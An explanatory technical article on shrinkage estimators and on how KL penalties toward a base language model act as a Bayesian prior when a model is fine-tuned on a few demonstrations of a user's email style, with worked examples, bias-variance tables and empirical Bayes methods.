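# Shrinkage toward a base model when behavior is specified by few demonstrations

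## What is shrinkage, and why does it help when data are scarce?

Shrinkage is a statistical method for estimating an unknown quantity from few observations. The statistician averages the observations, then moves that average part of the way toward a reference value chosen beforehand. This biases the estimate toward the reference value, but when observations are few and the reference value is reasonable, the estimate is closer to the truth on average. Developers do something similar when they train a language model on examples of a new behavior and penalize it for moving away from the model they started with.

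Suppose a user gives an AI system five emails she has written and wants it to write new ones as she would. The emails might show that she signs with an initial and avoids exclamation marks, but not how she would turn down an invitation or write to a stranger. The system fills those gaps from its earlier training. Each email, together with the request it answers, is a demonstration, an example of the wanted behavior. The base model is the model the system starts from. Here it would be an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to follow requests, rather than one that is only pretrained and so just continues text.

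Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, ran nearly this experiment with instruction-tuned models. They prompted the models with five writing samples from an ordinary person and a summary of what the new text should contain. For the email test, the writers were 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Classifiers trained to recognize authors ranked the right person among the five most likely authors for 79.8% of the real emails. For emails that GPT-4o wrote from the summary alone, the figure was 28.62%, much of it due to subject matter. Adding the five samples raised it to 59.65%, which closed about 60% of the gap between the model's default and the real author. Cho, Sharma and Jedema (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, attribute that default to training that aligns models "to the collective voice of many".

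### Language models as distributions

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. A model's style depends on which responses it gives high probability.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities, to make the demonstrated responses more probable. It increases the sum of log π(y_i | x_i) over the n demonstrations. Emails usually come without a matching prompt, so someone has to supply one. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) describes an email assistant, Panza, that uses a language model to write an instruction that each genuine email could have answered.

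That sum doesn't reward sensible writing on topics the five emails don't cover, and a large network can increase it by memorizing the emails word for word. Copying is a risk even when the samples are in a prompt and the weights stay fixed. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six recent models to imitate people who had written Amazon product reviews. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but an overlap analysis showed that it was reusing sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves.

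A developer can hold the model near its starting point by adding a penalty for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. This is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the log of how many times more probable the response is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

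The value of the KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the base model opens 90% of emails with "Dear" and 10% with "Hey", while the tuned model uses each half the time. Then KL(base || tuned) is 0.37 nats and KL(tuned || base) is 0.51. The first is the forward KL penalty, which averages over the base model's outputs, and the second is the reverse KL penalty, which averages over the tuned model's. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) covers both for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgments of its responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations as of 2026 use the reverse form, penalizing divergence on samples from the model being trained. It also warns that the common name "KL distance" is loose, since the divergence lacks the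 formal properties of a distance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the base model's distribution in such training as "a language prior and a trust region". "Prior" is a term from Bayesian statistics for the probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each of those values. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, which is the distribution over the unknown quantity after seeing the data.

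For two rival hypotheses, this means multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. Say one user in ten is habitually informal, and an informal user is six times as likely as a formal one to open an email with "Hey". Before any email, the odds of informality are 1 to 9. One "Hey" raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, so the user is still more likely to be formal because informal users are rare. A second "Hey", if the two are independent, raises the probability to 80%.

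### The one-dimensional case

Shrinkage follows from the same rule when the unknown is a single number. Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, built a system that predicts a person's email replies, and they represent the style of each reply by 20 numerical features. One such feature is enough here. Let y_i be the informality score of the user's i-th email and θ her long-run average, the figure that thousands of her emails would yield. θ is the target, and each email misses it by a random amount:

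y_i ~ N(θ, σ²),

a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The noise σ² covers real variation, because the same person may be curt with a colleague and chatty with a friend. The prior is

θ ~ N(μ0, τ²),

where μ0 is the base model's own average score and τ² measures how widely the averages of different users spread around it.

The logarithm of prior times likelihood, without the terms that do not involve θ, is

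−Σ (y_i − θ)² / (2σ²) − (θ − μ0)² / (2τ²).

The first term penalizes values of θ far from the emails, the second values far from the base model. To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to θ to zero:

n(ȳ − θ) / σ² = (θ − μ0) / τ²,

where ȳ is the average score of the n emails. Multiplying both sides by σ², writing n0 for σ²/τ² and solving for θ gives the estimate

θ̂ = Bμ0 + (1 − B)ȳ, with B = n0 / (n0 + n).

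The log posterior is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is another normal distribution and its peak is also its mean. The shrinkage factor B is the weight on the base model, and the emails get the remaining 1 − B.

Strimmer Lab's *Bayesian learning in practice* describes n0 as the sample size that the prior implies, with the prior acting as pseudodata. The estimate is the average score of the n real emails and n0 imaginary ones that each score μ0. A vague prior adds almost nothing. *The Normal Model* (2025) applies the formula to the wing lengths of nine moths, with a prior centered on 19.5 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm. The measurements average 18.144 mm and the posterior mean is 18.147 mm, because the prior counts for less than a fiftieth of one measurement.

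Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, used the quadratic term when fine-tuning image classifiers, with the pretrained weights in place of μ0, and pointed out that such a penalty can be read as the log of a prior. It is less obvious that a KL penalty on a language model's outputs has the same effect.

The running example uses σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, so n0 = 4 and the base model counts for as much as four emails. B is 0.8 after one email, 0.5 after four, and about 0.17 after twenty. For the user with five emails, B = 4/9, so the base model gets 44% of the weight.

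These values are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. There is also some reason to doubt that a model averages the samples in its prompt this way. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten, their measures of imitation barely changed, whereas the formula with n0 = 4 would raise the weight on the samples from 33% to 71%. The formula describes what a good estimator would do with the emails, but we would have to check separately whether a given training method does the same.

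### Bias and variance

A user's four emails rarely average exactly θ, and if their average is extreme, that is probably partly due to luck. Moving the estimate toward the base model can correct for some of this luck, although if the emails do average exactly θ, going halfway toward the base model can only do harm. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) gives the example of coronary bypass surgery results at ten New York hospitals. The best hospital scored about two standard errors above the state average. Its true quality was probably lower than that, because the top scorer in any group tends to be both good and lucky.

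To see what shrinkage gains, hold θ fixed and consider all the sets of n emails that the user might have handed over. The error of the estimate is

θ̂ − θ = B(μ0 − θ) + (1 − B)(ȳ − θ).

The first part is the same whichever emails she picks. The second changes from one set to the next and averages zero, and ȳ has variance σ²/n. Squaring the error and averaging over the possible sets makes the cross term vanish, leaving

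mean squared error = B²(θ − μ0)² + (1 − B)²σ²/n.

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. Setting B = 0 gives the plain average, which has no bias and an error of σ²/n.

Now put the user's target 0.5 away from the base model and let her supply four emails. The squared bias is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the variance is also 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Together they make 0.125, against 0.25 for the plain average. Shrinkage has halved the error. With the distance held at 0.5, other numbers of emails give:

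| Emails (n) | B | Squared bias | Variance | Error with shrinkage | Error of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.050 |

Shrinkage removes four fifths of the error when there is one email but only a sixth when there are twenty, because the plain average of twenty emails is already a good estimate.

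*Understanding Shrinkage Estimators* (Rasmusen, 2021) gives a simple example of why a little bias can be worth accepting. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of Y and have one observation of Y, with a variance of 20, and one of Z, which has the same variance but a mean two units higher. Averaging the two observations introduces a bias of 1 and, if they are independent, cuts the variance to 10, so the mean squared error drops from 20 to 11. With a billion observations of each, averaging in Z would be a mistake, because the variance would be negligible either way and the bias would still be 1.

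Rasmusen also derives the best weight on a reference value when its distance d from the truth is known. For n emails, this weight is (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + d²). B is the same expression with τ² in place of d², so the Bayesian weight is best for a user at a distance of exactly τ. The running example therefore favors shrinkage, since its distance of 0.5 equals τ. Its error is still representative, because if users follow the prior, the error averaged over all of them is σ²/(n0 + n), which is also 0.125 for four emails. Shrinkage then removes a fraction B of the plain average's error. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* works through an equivalent case, where the prior variance equals the variance of the observation and shrinking halfway also removes half the average error.

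An individual user's error can be larger than the average. For a user at a distance of 1 from the base model, the error with four emails is 0.3125, which is more than it would be without shrinkage. The prior's assumption that users scatter evenly around the base model may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that an AI-text detector classed 99.2% of the real Enron emails as human, but only 0.1% of those GPT-4o wrote without samples. They caution that the detector may be especially sensitive to OpenAI's models, though the figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash was also only 1.88%. Gupta and Ishihara found that most models' imitations lay in their own region, largely separate from the writing of the people they were imitating. If real users mostly lie to one side of the model, μ0 is the wrong center for the prior, and a typical user is further from it than the spread among users would suggest.

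The outcome thus depends on the number of demonstrations n, the prior sample size n0, and the distance from the base model to the target. A developer knows n and in effect chooses n0 by deciding how heavily to penalize departures from the base model. She has to guess the distance, because it depends on the user's true average, which the emails were supposed to reveal.

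## In what sense does a KL penalty shrink a model toward its base?

For the informality score, a KL penalty shrinks the estimate exactly as a normal prior does. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with means θ and μ0 and the same variance σ² is (θ − μ0)²/(2σ²), in either order. Subtracting λ times this divergence from the log-likelihood of the emails has the same effect as a normal prior on θ with mean μ0 and variance τ² = σ²/λ. Since n0 = σ²/τ², the penalty's weight λ equals the prior sample size n0, and λ = 4 reproduces every figure in the running example.

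But a language model produces text, and a distribution over texts has no single mean to move. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the order of the two models in the divergence, and on whether the model learns from demonstrations or from a reward. For simplicity, suppose that a prompt has a finite set of possible responses and that the developer can set the probability of each one freely. Suppose also that the user turned down five similar invitations with the same joke, and that we treat the invitations as one prompt. The base model gives that joke a probability of 1%.

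### Demonstrations with a forward penalty

Let c(y) be the number of demonstrations with response y, and n their total. The developer maximizes

Σ c(y) log π(y) − λ KL(π0 || π),

where π0 is the base model and π the tuned one. The only part of the divergence that involves π is −Σ π0(y) log π(y), so apart from a constant the objective is

Σ [c(y) + λπ0(y)] log π(y).

This is the log-likelihood of a larger data set, in which λπ0(y) imaginary copies of each response join the real ones. The probabilities must add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier for that constraint makes [c(y) + λπ0(y)] / π(y) the same for every response, which gives

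π(y) = [c(y) + λπ0(y)] / (n + λ).

The result is an arithmetic average of the demonstrated frequencies and the base model's probabilities, with B = λ/(n + λ). With λ = 5, the joke's probability is (5 + 0.05)/10, or 50.5%.

The formula is much older than its use here. In *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, MacKay and Peto (1995) predicted the next word of a text from word counts. Their prior was a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one) with mean m and strength α. The predicted probability of word i, seen F_i times, was (F_i + αm_i)/(ΣF + α). They called αm_i an "effective initial count" and described α as the number of samples at which the data begin to outweigh the prior. Speech engineers reached the same result by starting from a penalty. In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*,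 Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) adapted a speech recognizer to small amounts of new data while penalizing departures from the original network's outputs. They showed that the penalty is equivalent to training on a changed target distribution. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) presents the method as a guard against overfitting.

Two implementation details change what λ means. First, the objective above sums over demonstrations, whereas training code usually averages. If the developer averages the log-likelihood and keeps a fixed coefficient b on the penalty, then λ is nb, and the base model's weight B stays at b/(1 + b) however many demonstrations there are. Second, a penalty applied at each token averages the probabilities of tokens, not of whole responses. A joke that takes three tokens, each with a base probability of 1% given those before it, would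 end up at 0.505³, or about 13%.

### Rewards with a reverse penalty

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a reward r(y), a score for each response, and usually penalizes the reverse divergence:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π || π0).

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, goes through the solution step by step. With a multiplier κ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

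r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1] − κ = 0.

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that does not depend on y into a constant Z, gives

π(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Lambert calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. Its log-probability for a response y is the base model's log-probability plus r(y)/β, minus log Z, which is the same for every response.

To see the averaging, suppose the developer has a target distribution q in mind and uses log[q(y)/π0(y)] as the reward. Then, for β of at least 1,

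log π(y) = (1 − 1/β) log π0(y) + (1/β) log q(y) − log Z,

so the tuned model is a weighted average of base and target in log-probabilities. (A developer can also average two models this way while generating text, with no training.) The two kinds of average can differ a good deal. If the base model gives the joke 1% and the target gives it 90%, the arithmetic midpoint is 45.5%. The midpoint in logs, with the other responses keeping their proportions, is 23%, because a low probability in either distribution pulls the result down.

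Now suppose the joke has reward r and every other response has reward zero. Raising the joke's probability from 1% to 50% changes its odds from 1:99 to 1:1, so exp(r/β) must be 99 and r/β about 4.6. If the joke's base probability were one in a million, r/β would have to be 13.8. Each further tenfold drop in the base probability adds 2.3 to the required r/β. Under the forward penalty on demonstrations, these drops hardly change the result. With five demonstrations and λ = 5, the one-in-a-million joke still gets a probability of 50%.

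*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a reward combined with a forward KL penalty. In the notation used here, it is π(y) = βπ0(y)/(κ − r(y)), with κ larger than the highest reward. A joke with a base probability of 1% then needs r/β of only 1.96 to reach 50%, and a joke at one in a million needs 2.0. The paper argues from this that a forward penalty cannot stop a model from collapsing onto one strategy once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

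### Demonstrations with a reverse penalty

Fine-tuning on demonstrations with a reverse penalty has no such tidy solution. It helps to work with logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Raising the logit of response y changes the log-likelihood at the rate c(y) − nπ(y). *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the corresponding rate for the reverse divergence, and setting the two against each other gives the first-order condition

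c(y) − nπ(y) = λπ(y) [log(π(y)/π0(y)) − KL(π || π0)].

Here π(y) appears both inside and outside a logarithm, and the divergence on the right also depends on all the other probabilities. This is easy to solve numerically, but the solution isn't an average of anything simple.

As π0(y) falls, the right-hand side grows without limit under the reverse penalty, but under the forward penalty it is λ[π(y) − π0(y)], which can never exceed λ. If the tuned model gives the joke a probability of 50%, lowering its base probability from 1% to one in a million raises the forward pull from 0.49λ to 0.50λ and the reverse pull from 1.15λ to 3.45λ. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) observed this growth in training, where the KL term and the gradients exploded as the reference policy's predictive variance approached zero.

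The table gives the optimum for the joke under each penalty, with five demonstrations out of five and λ = 5. The last two columns give the reward, expressed as r/β, that would bring the optimum to 50%.

| Base probability | Demonstrations, forward | Demonstrations, reverse | r/β needed, forward | r/β needed, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 48% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 28% | 1.96 | 4.6 |
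| 0.0001% | 50% | 9% | 2.0 | 13.8 |

Demonstrations raise a response's probability more slowly under the reverse penalty than under the forward one, but they still raise it substantially. If all twenty demonstrations are the joke and its base probability is 1%, its probability reaches 80% under the forward penalty and 72% under the reverse one. Each penalty scales the probabilities of all responses the user never gave by a common factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the base model.

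*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) penalizes the forward divergence from a pretrained model, and found that this scored better than penalizing the reverse divergence on medical and general-knowledge tests. In distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model trained with a reverse loss barely learned new facts. The mechanism there is slightly different, because the gradient of a reverse loss is proportional to the probability the learner already gives a token, so it almost vanishes for tokens with very low probability.

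### Small changes to the weights

So far the developer has set probabilities directly. In practice she adjusts a network's weights, and if the adjustment is small, the forward and reverse divergences are nearly equal. When tuning cut the share of emails that open with "Dear" from 90% to half, they were 0.37 and 0.51 nats. With a cut only to 88%, they are 0.0020 and 0.0021. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the two divergences converging in the same way under a very strong reverse penalty, which pushes the divergence toward zero but also suppresses useful exploration.

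Write w0 for the base model's weights and δ for the change. Both divergences are zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so neither has a slope there, and the first term that matters is quadratic. It is the same for both:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π(y) ∇log π(y)ᵀ over the base model's own outputs. It measures how much a small change in the weights alters the model's output distribution. A weight that hardly affects the output can move a long way while adding little to the KL penalty.

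The logarithm of a normal density is also quadratic, so subtracting (λ/2) δᵀFδ from the log-likelihood has the same effect as a normal prior over the weights, centered on w0, with covariance (λF)⁻¹. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, make this argument for a reverse penalty on instruction-tuned Qwen models. They take the prior probability of a model to be proportional to exp(−β KL), so the base model is the most probable and other models become exponentially less probable as their outputs diverge from it. Their final expression for the covariance, ½F⁻¹, omits the penalty's weight, β. Carrying the expansion through gives (βF)⁻¹, so a stronger penalty means a narrower prior.

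We can now recover the formula for the informality score. Let ŵ be the weights that fit the demonstrations best, and suppose that the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic around them, with each demonstration contributing a curvature of F. The best compromise is then

w = (λw0 + nŵ) / (λ + n).

This is shrinkage with n0 = λ, and it holds for either direction of the penalty. The result depends heavily on the assumption about curvature, which is reasonable if the demonstrations and the penalty cover the same kinds of prompts and ŵ is close to w0. The second condition fails when a user's style is far from the base model's.

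Li and colleagues used a penalty they named L2-SP, which is the squared distance from the starting weights, (α/2)‖w − w0‖². Its prior has the same variance in every direction, whether or not the direction affects the outputs. Under what they call highly simplifying assumptions, they showed that the solution is a weighted average of w0 and ŵ along each principal direction of the loss's curvature. If the curvature in a direction is h, the weight on w0 is α/(h + α). Writing h as nf, where f is the curvature from one example, gives a prior sample size n0 of α/f. L2-SP therefore has a separate n0 for each direction, which is larger where each example provides less information, whereas the KL penalty in the idealized case above has the same n0 in every direction.

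Li and colleagues tried a version of L2-SP that uses the diagonal of F to measure changes in terms of behavior, but it made no difference to accuracy on the new tasks. On a data set of dog breeds, both penalties reached 85.1% accuracy, against 81.4% for ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. On Caltech 256, a set of everyday objects, plain L2-SP gained 2.0 points over weight decay with 30 training images per class and 1.1 points with 60, as we would expect from a prior. The Fisher weighting did help slightly with retention. After training on dog breeds, accuracy on the original task dropped by 4.2 points with the weighting, 4.7 with plain L2-SP, and 14.1 with weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the Fisher metric matters less when only the new task counts, because it measures which weights were important for the old task. These were image classifiers, so the result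 may not carry over to language models.

### A prior over outputs or a prior over models

People who call the base model a "prior" mean one of two things, and the difference affects what the penalty's weight can tell us.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the output itself as the unknown quantity. The base model is a prior over texts, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and multiplying the two gives the reward-tilted distribution as the posterior. The tuned model is meant to match the whole posterior. The paper shows that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the reverse divergence from the tuned model to the posterior, which is variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian inference. The penalty is therefore necessary, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the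 highest-scoring text and the model no longer produces varied text.

In shrinkage, the unknown is the model that would behave as the user wants. The prior is a distribution over models centered on the base, and the demonstrations are the evidence that updates it to a posterior over models. The tuned model is a single model chosen from that posterior.

Suppose the tuned model makes the joke half the time. If the base model is a prior over outputs, 50% describes how the posterior divides its probability among texts. If the prior is over models, 50% could mean either that the user probably jokes in half her replies or that she is equally likely to always joke or never joke. These two possibilities give the same prediction for a single reply but very different predictions for five, and we can't tell from the tuned model alone which is right.

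More data also has a different effect under a KL penalty. A second batch of demonstrations lowers B, because n grows while n0 stays fixed. A second batch of preference judgments may improve the estimate of r, but if the reward was already accurate, the posterior over outputs doesn't change. β sets how much a unit of reward counts as evidence, and more data doesn't reduce its influence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. A prior over models offers more guidance in principle, because λ stands for σ²/τ² and a developer with many users could try to estimate both.

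They also mention that the Bayesian view did not explain a result from RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model. For small changes, the quadratic approximation does predict a square root, because reward rises in proportion to the change in the weights and divergence in proportion to its square. It is harder to explain why the relationship should last throughout training, when the changes are no longer small.

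Fan's paper brings both kinds of prior into one scheme. It covers supervised fine-tuning, in-context learning (in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt), reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and on-policy distillation (in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of its own outputs). In Fan's account, each method targets a posterior and then fits a model to it by minimizing a forward divergence. For in-context learning, the prior is over tasks and is closely related to the prior over models. For reinforcement learning, the prior is the reference model's distribution over outputs, which remains a different kind of prior even though the methods share a template.

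The scheme assumes that the examples within a task are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also assumes that the network is flexible enough to approximate the ideal Bayesian predictor, and that training on many tasks has made it do so. For reinforcement learning, rewards must have an upper bound, and the reference model must give some probability to every response that the tuned model might produce. Fan restricts the equivalence to "objectives and update forms" and does not claim that the practical algorithms are the same.

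The weak step for a user with five emails is the one from in-context learning to supervised fine-tuning. Fan shows that fine-tuning recovers the Bayesian prediction if the training examples are sampled from that prediction, but the user's emails are sampled from her own style. Fitting them by maximum likelihood reproduces the emails without shrinkage unless the developer adds a penalty, and the fine-tuning Fan analyzes has no penalty.

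Fan's experiments also show that training methods with the same target can change a model's weights in different directions. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, changed the weights in almost identical directions when the training samples stayed close to the reference model, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. When the samples moved further from the reference model, the similarity fell to between 0.107 and 0.358. Reward-weighted fine-tuning, which trains on sampled responses weighted by exp(r/β), in theory aims at the same posterior, but its similarity to GRPO was only 0.1 to 0.2 even when the samples stayed close.

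### Where a network departs from the formulas

If a model were a table with a separate row of responses for each prompt, the demonstrations and penalty would change only the rows they apply to. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training it on five emails about invitations can alter how it writes condolences or code. The penalty restrains such changes only on the prompts for which the developer computes it. Riemer and colleagues compute their penalty on the prompts of the new task, and add ordinary web text to the training data to protect the model's other abilities.

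In the prior over weights, F is an average over particular prompts, so the choice of prompts is part of the prior. If a change to the weights affects the model's behavior only on other prompts, its Fisher information is zero and the prior variance in that direction is infinite. The penalty therefore encodes a belief that the tuned model resembles the base model on the chosen prompts and complete indifference about the others, even if the developer thinks of it as a belief about the model's behavior in general.

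Gradient descent also returns a single set of weights, which is at best the peak of the posterior. MacKay and Peto warned that the peak has no fundamental status, because a nonlinear change of variables can move it anywhere. For example, suppose we have one demonstration of the joke and a Dirichlet prior with a mean of 1% for the joke and a strength of 5. The posterior mean is 1.05/6, or 17.5%. The posterior peaks at 1.25% when plotted against the joke's probability, but at 17.5% when plotted against the log-odds. The forward penalty also gives 17.5%, so in a table it matches the posterior mean exactly. This match isn't guaranteed in a network with billions of weights. Even where it holds, the tuned model does not store the posterior's standard deviation, which is about 14 percentage points.

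Training can shrink a model toward its base without any penalty in the objective. Li and colleagues describe early stopping as an implicit bias toward the starting point, and for a quadratic loss we can say how strong it is. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining distance to ŵ, in a direction with curvature h, by 1 − ηh. After t steps the weight on the base model is

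B = (1 − ηh)^t.

If ηh is 0.01, B falls to 0.5 after 69 steps. In a direction with a tenth of that curvature, B is still 0.93 after the same number of steps. As with L2-SP, the weights move most in the directions where the demonstrations are most informative, but here the developer sets the amount of shrinkage by choosing when to stop training.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, in the form of a product of two thin matrices. Corrections of that form are unrestricted and all others are impossible, so B is in effect 0 in some directions and 1 in the rest. This shrinkage is crude because the permitted directions may include harmful ones. Riemer and colleagues trained adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model and found that LoRA alone could still badly damage the model's general abilities, even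 with small data sets and few training steps.

Reinforcement learning also tends to keep a model near its base. Lambert cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that, among the many policies that solve a new task, training on the model's own samples favors those close to the original in KL divergence. He also reports that some 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty toward a reference model. A model trained this way may still end up near its base, but there is no λ or β from which to calculate how many demonstrations the base model was worth.

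## What does empirical Bayes add to a fixed penalty?

A developer who fixes the penalty's weight λ in advance is guessing how much her users differ. Since λ = σ²/τ², the weight of 4 in the running example is right if users' true averages have a variance of 0.25 around the base model. If the variance is 1, lowering the weight to 1 would cut the average error with four emails from 0.31 to 0.20. If the variance is only 0.01, the best weight is 100, and a weight of 4 gives nearly seven times the average error of the best weight. Empirical Bayes methods instead estimate τ² from many problems of the same kind, so the data determine how far to shrink.

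### Learning the prior from repeated problems

In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins considered a repeated estimation problem in which the unknown quantity is drawn each time from the same distribution G. The statistician knows how the observations depend on the unknown quantity, but not G. If she also knew the true values in the earlier problems, she could use their distribution as her prior. Usually she has only the earlier observations, but Robbins showed that these can be enough.

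Suppose a user's emails contain exclamation marks at a long-run rate of Λ per email, and the number in any one email follows a Poisson distribution, with probabilities e^(−Λ)Λ^x/x!. Let p(x) be the proportion of all users' emails that contain x of them. For a user whose only email contains x marks, the best estimate of Λ is the posterior mean,

∫ Λ · [e^(−Λ)Λ^x/x!] dG(Λ) / p(x).

Multiplying and dividing the numerator by x + 1 turns it into (x + 1) times the probability of x + 1 marks, averaged over G. That average is p(x + 1), so the estimate is

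(x + 1) p(x + 1) / p(x),

and G has dropped out. If we have one email from each of 1,000 users, and 500 contain no exclamation marks, 200 contain one and 100 contain two, then a user with none gets an estimate of 1 × 200/500, or 0.4 per email. A user with one gets 2 × 100/200, or 1.0. We never had to say what distribution the users' rates follow.

Robbins also calculated how much a prior can reduce error. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, the best estimate from a single count x is (x + 100)/11. This gives the count a weight of 1/11 and the population mean a weight of 10/11, and the average squared error is one eleventh of what it would be with the count alone. He left open whether the version with estimated proportions reaches the ideal accuracy as the number of problems grows. That version certainly needs many problems, because it relies on the share of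 emails at each individual value of x.

### The James–Stein estimator

Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, arrived at a shrinkage rule that works with far fewer problems, and they did so without assuming any prior. Suppose there are k unknown numbers θ_1, …, θ_k, such as the true informality scores of k users, and one estimate x_i of each, with an independent normal error of variance v. For users with n emails each, x_i is the average score and v is σ²/n. Let μ0 be any target chosen beforehand, and let S = Σ(x_i − μ0)² be the total squared distance of the averages from it. For k of at least three, the James–Stein estimate is

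θ̂_i = μ0 + [1 − (k − 2)v/S] (x_i − μ0).

This is the shrinkage formula with (k − 2)v/S in place of B. When the averages lie far from the target, S is large, so the estimates stay close to the averages.

James and Stein proved that this estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than the plain averages, whatever the true values are. Shrinking toward the base model therefore helps even if it writes like none of the users, although the reduction in error is tiny when μ0 is far from the users' true values. If every user's true value equals μ0, the expected total error drops from kv to 2v.

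The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a short proof, which also shows where the number three comes from. Take v = 1, and subtract c(x_i − μ0)/S from each x_i, where c is a constant still to be chosen. The expected total squared error is

k − 2c E[Σ (x_i − θ_i)(x_i − μ0)/S] + c² E[1/S].

The middle term seems to depend on the unknown θ_i. But integrating by parts against the normal density replaces multiplication by x_i − θ_i with differentiation with respect to x_i. The derivative of (x_i − μ0)/S is 1/S − 2(x_i − μ0)²/S², and adding these up over all i gives (k − 2)/S. The error is therefore

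k − [2c(k − 2) − c²] E[1/S].

Whatever the true values are, the best c is k − 2, which leaves an error of k − (k − 2)² E[1/S]. This is less than k whenever k > 2. With k = 2 the best c is zero, so this kind of rule can't improve on the plain averages. James and Stein also show that no estimator of any kind dominates the plain averages when there are one or two unknowns.

A prior makes the rule easier to understand. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, suppose that the θ_i come from a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance τ². Each x_i then has variance v + τ² around μ0, and (k − 2)v/S is an unbiased estimate of v/(v + τ²). When v = σ²/n, that fraction equals n0/(n0 + n), which is B. So the James–Stein estimator is the Bayesian one with its shrinkage factor estimated from the data. Robbins had reserved the name "empirical Bayes"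 for problems with a genuine prior to estimate. The textbook chapter says that Efron and Morris "hijacked" it in 1973 for estimators like this one.

Not knowing τ² adds little to the average error. When users follow the prior, the chapter gives this error as 1 + 2v/(kτ²) times what it would be with τ² known. In the running example with four emails, v and τ² are both 0.25, so the error rises from 0.125 to 0.208 with three users, 0.150 with ten and 0.1275 with a hundred.

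Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 baseball players, using each man's batting average over his first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict his average over the rest of it. They also estimated the center of the prior, using the players' common average, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 and requires at least four players. The estimated weight on the common average was 0.79, which corresponds to a prior sample size of about 170 at bats. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and predicted better than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players, but it pulled Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, much too far toward the common average.

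### Estimating τ² from a handful of users

We can also estimate τ² directly. A user's average differs from the base model's score partly because her style differs and partly because of which emails she happened to supply. The two contributions are independent, so their variances add:

average of (x_i − μ0)² ≈ τ² + σ²/n.

Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves an estimate of τ². Sometimes the difference is negative, which a variance can't be, so the usual practice is to replace negative results with zero:

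τ̂² = max(0, observed variance − average sampling variance).

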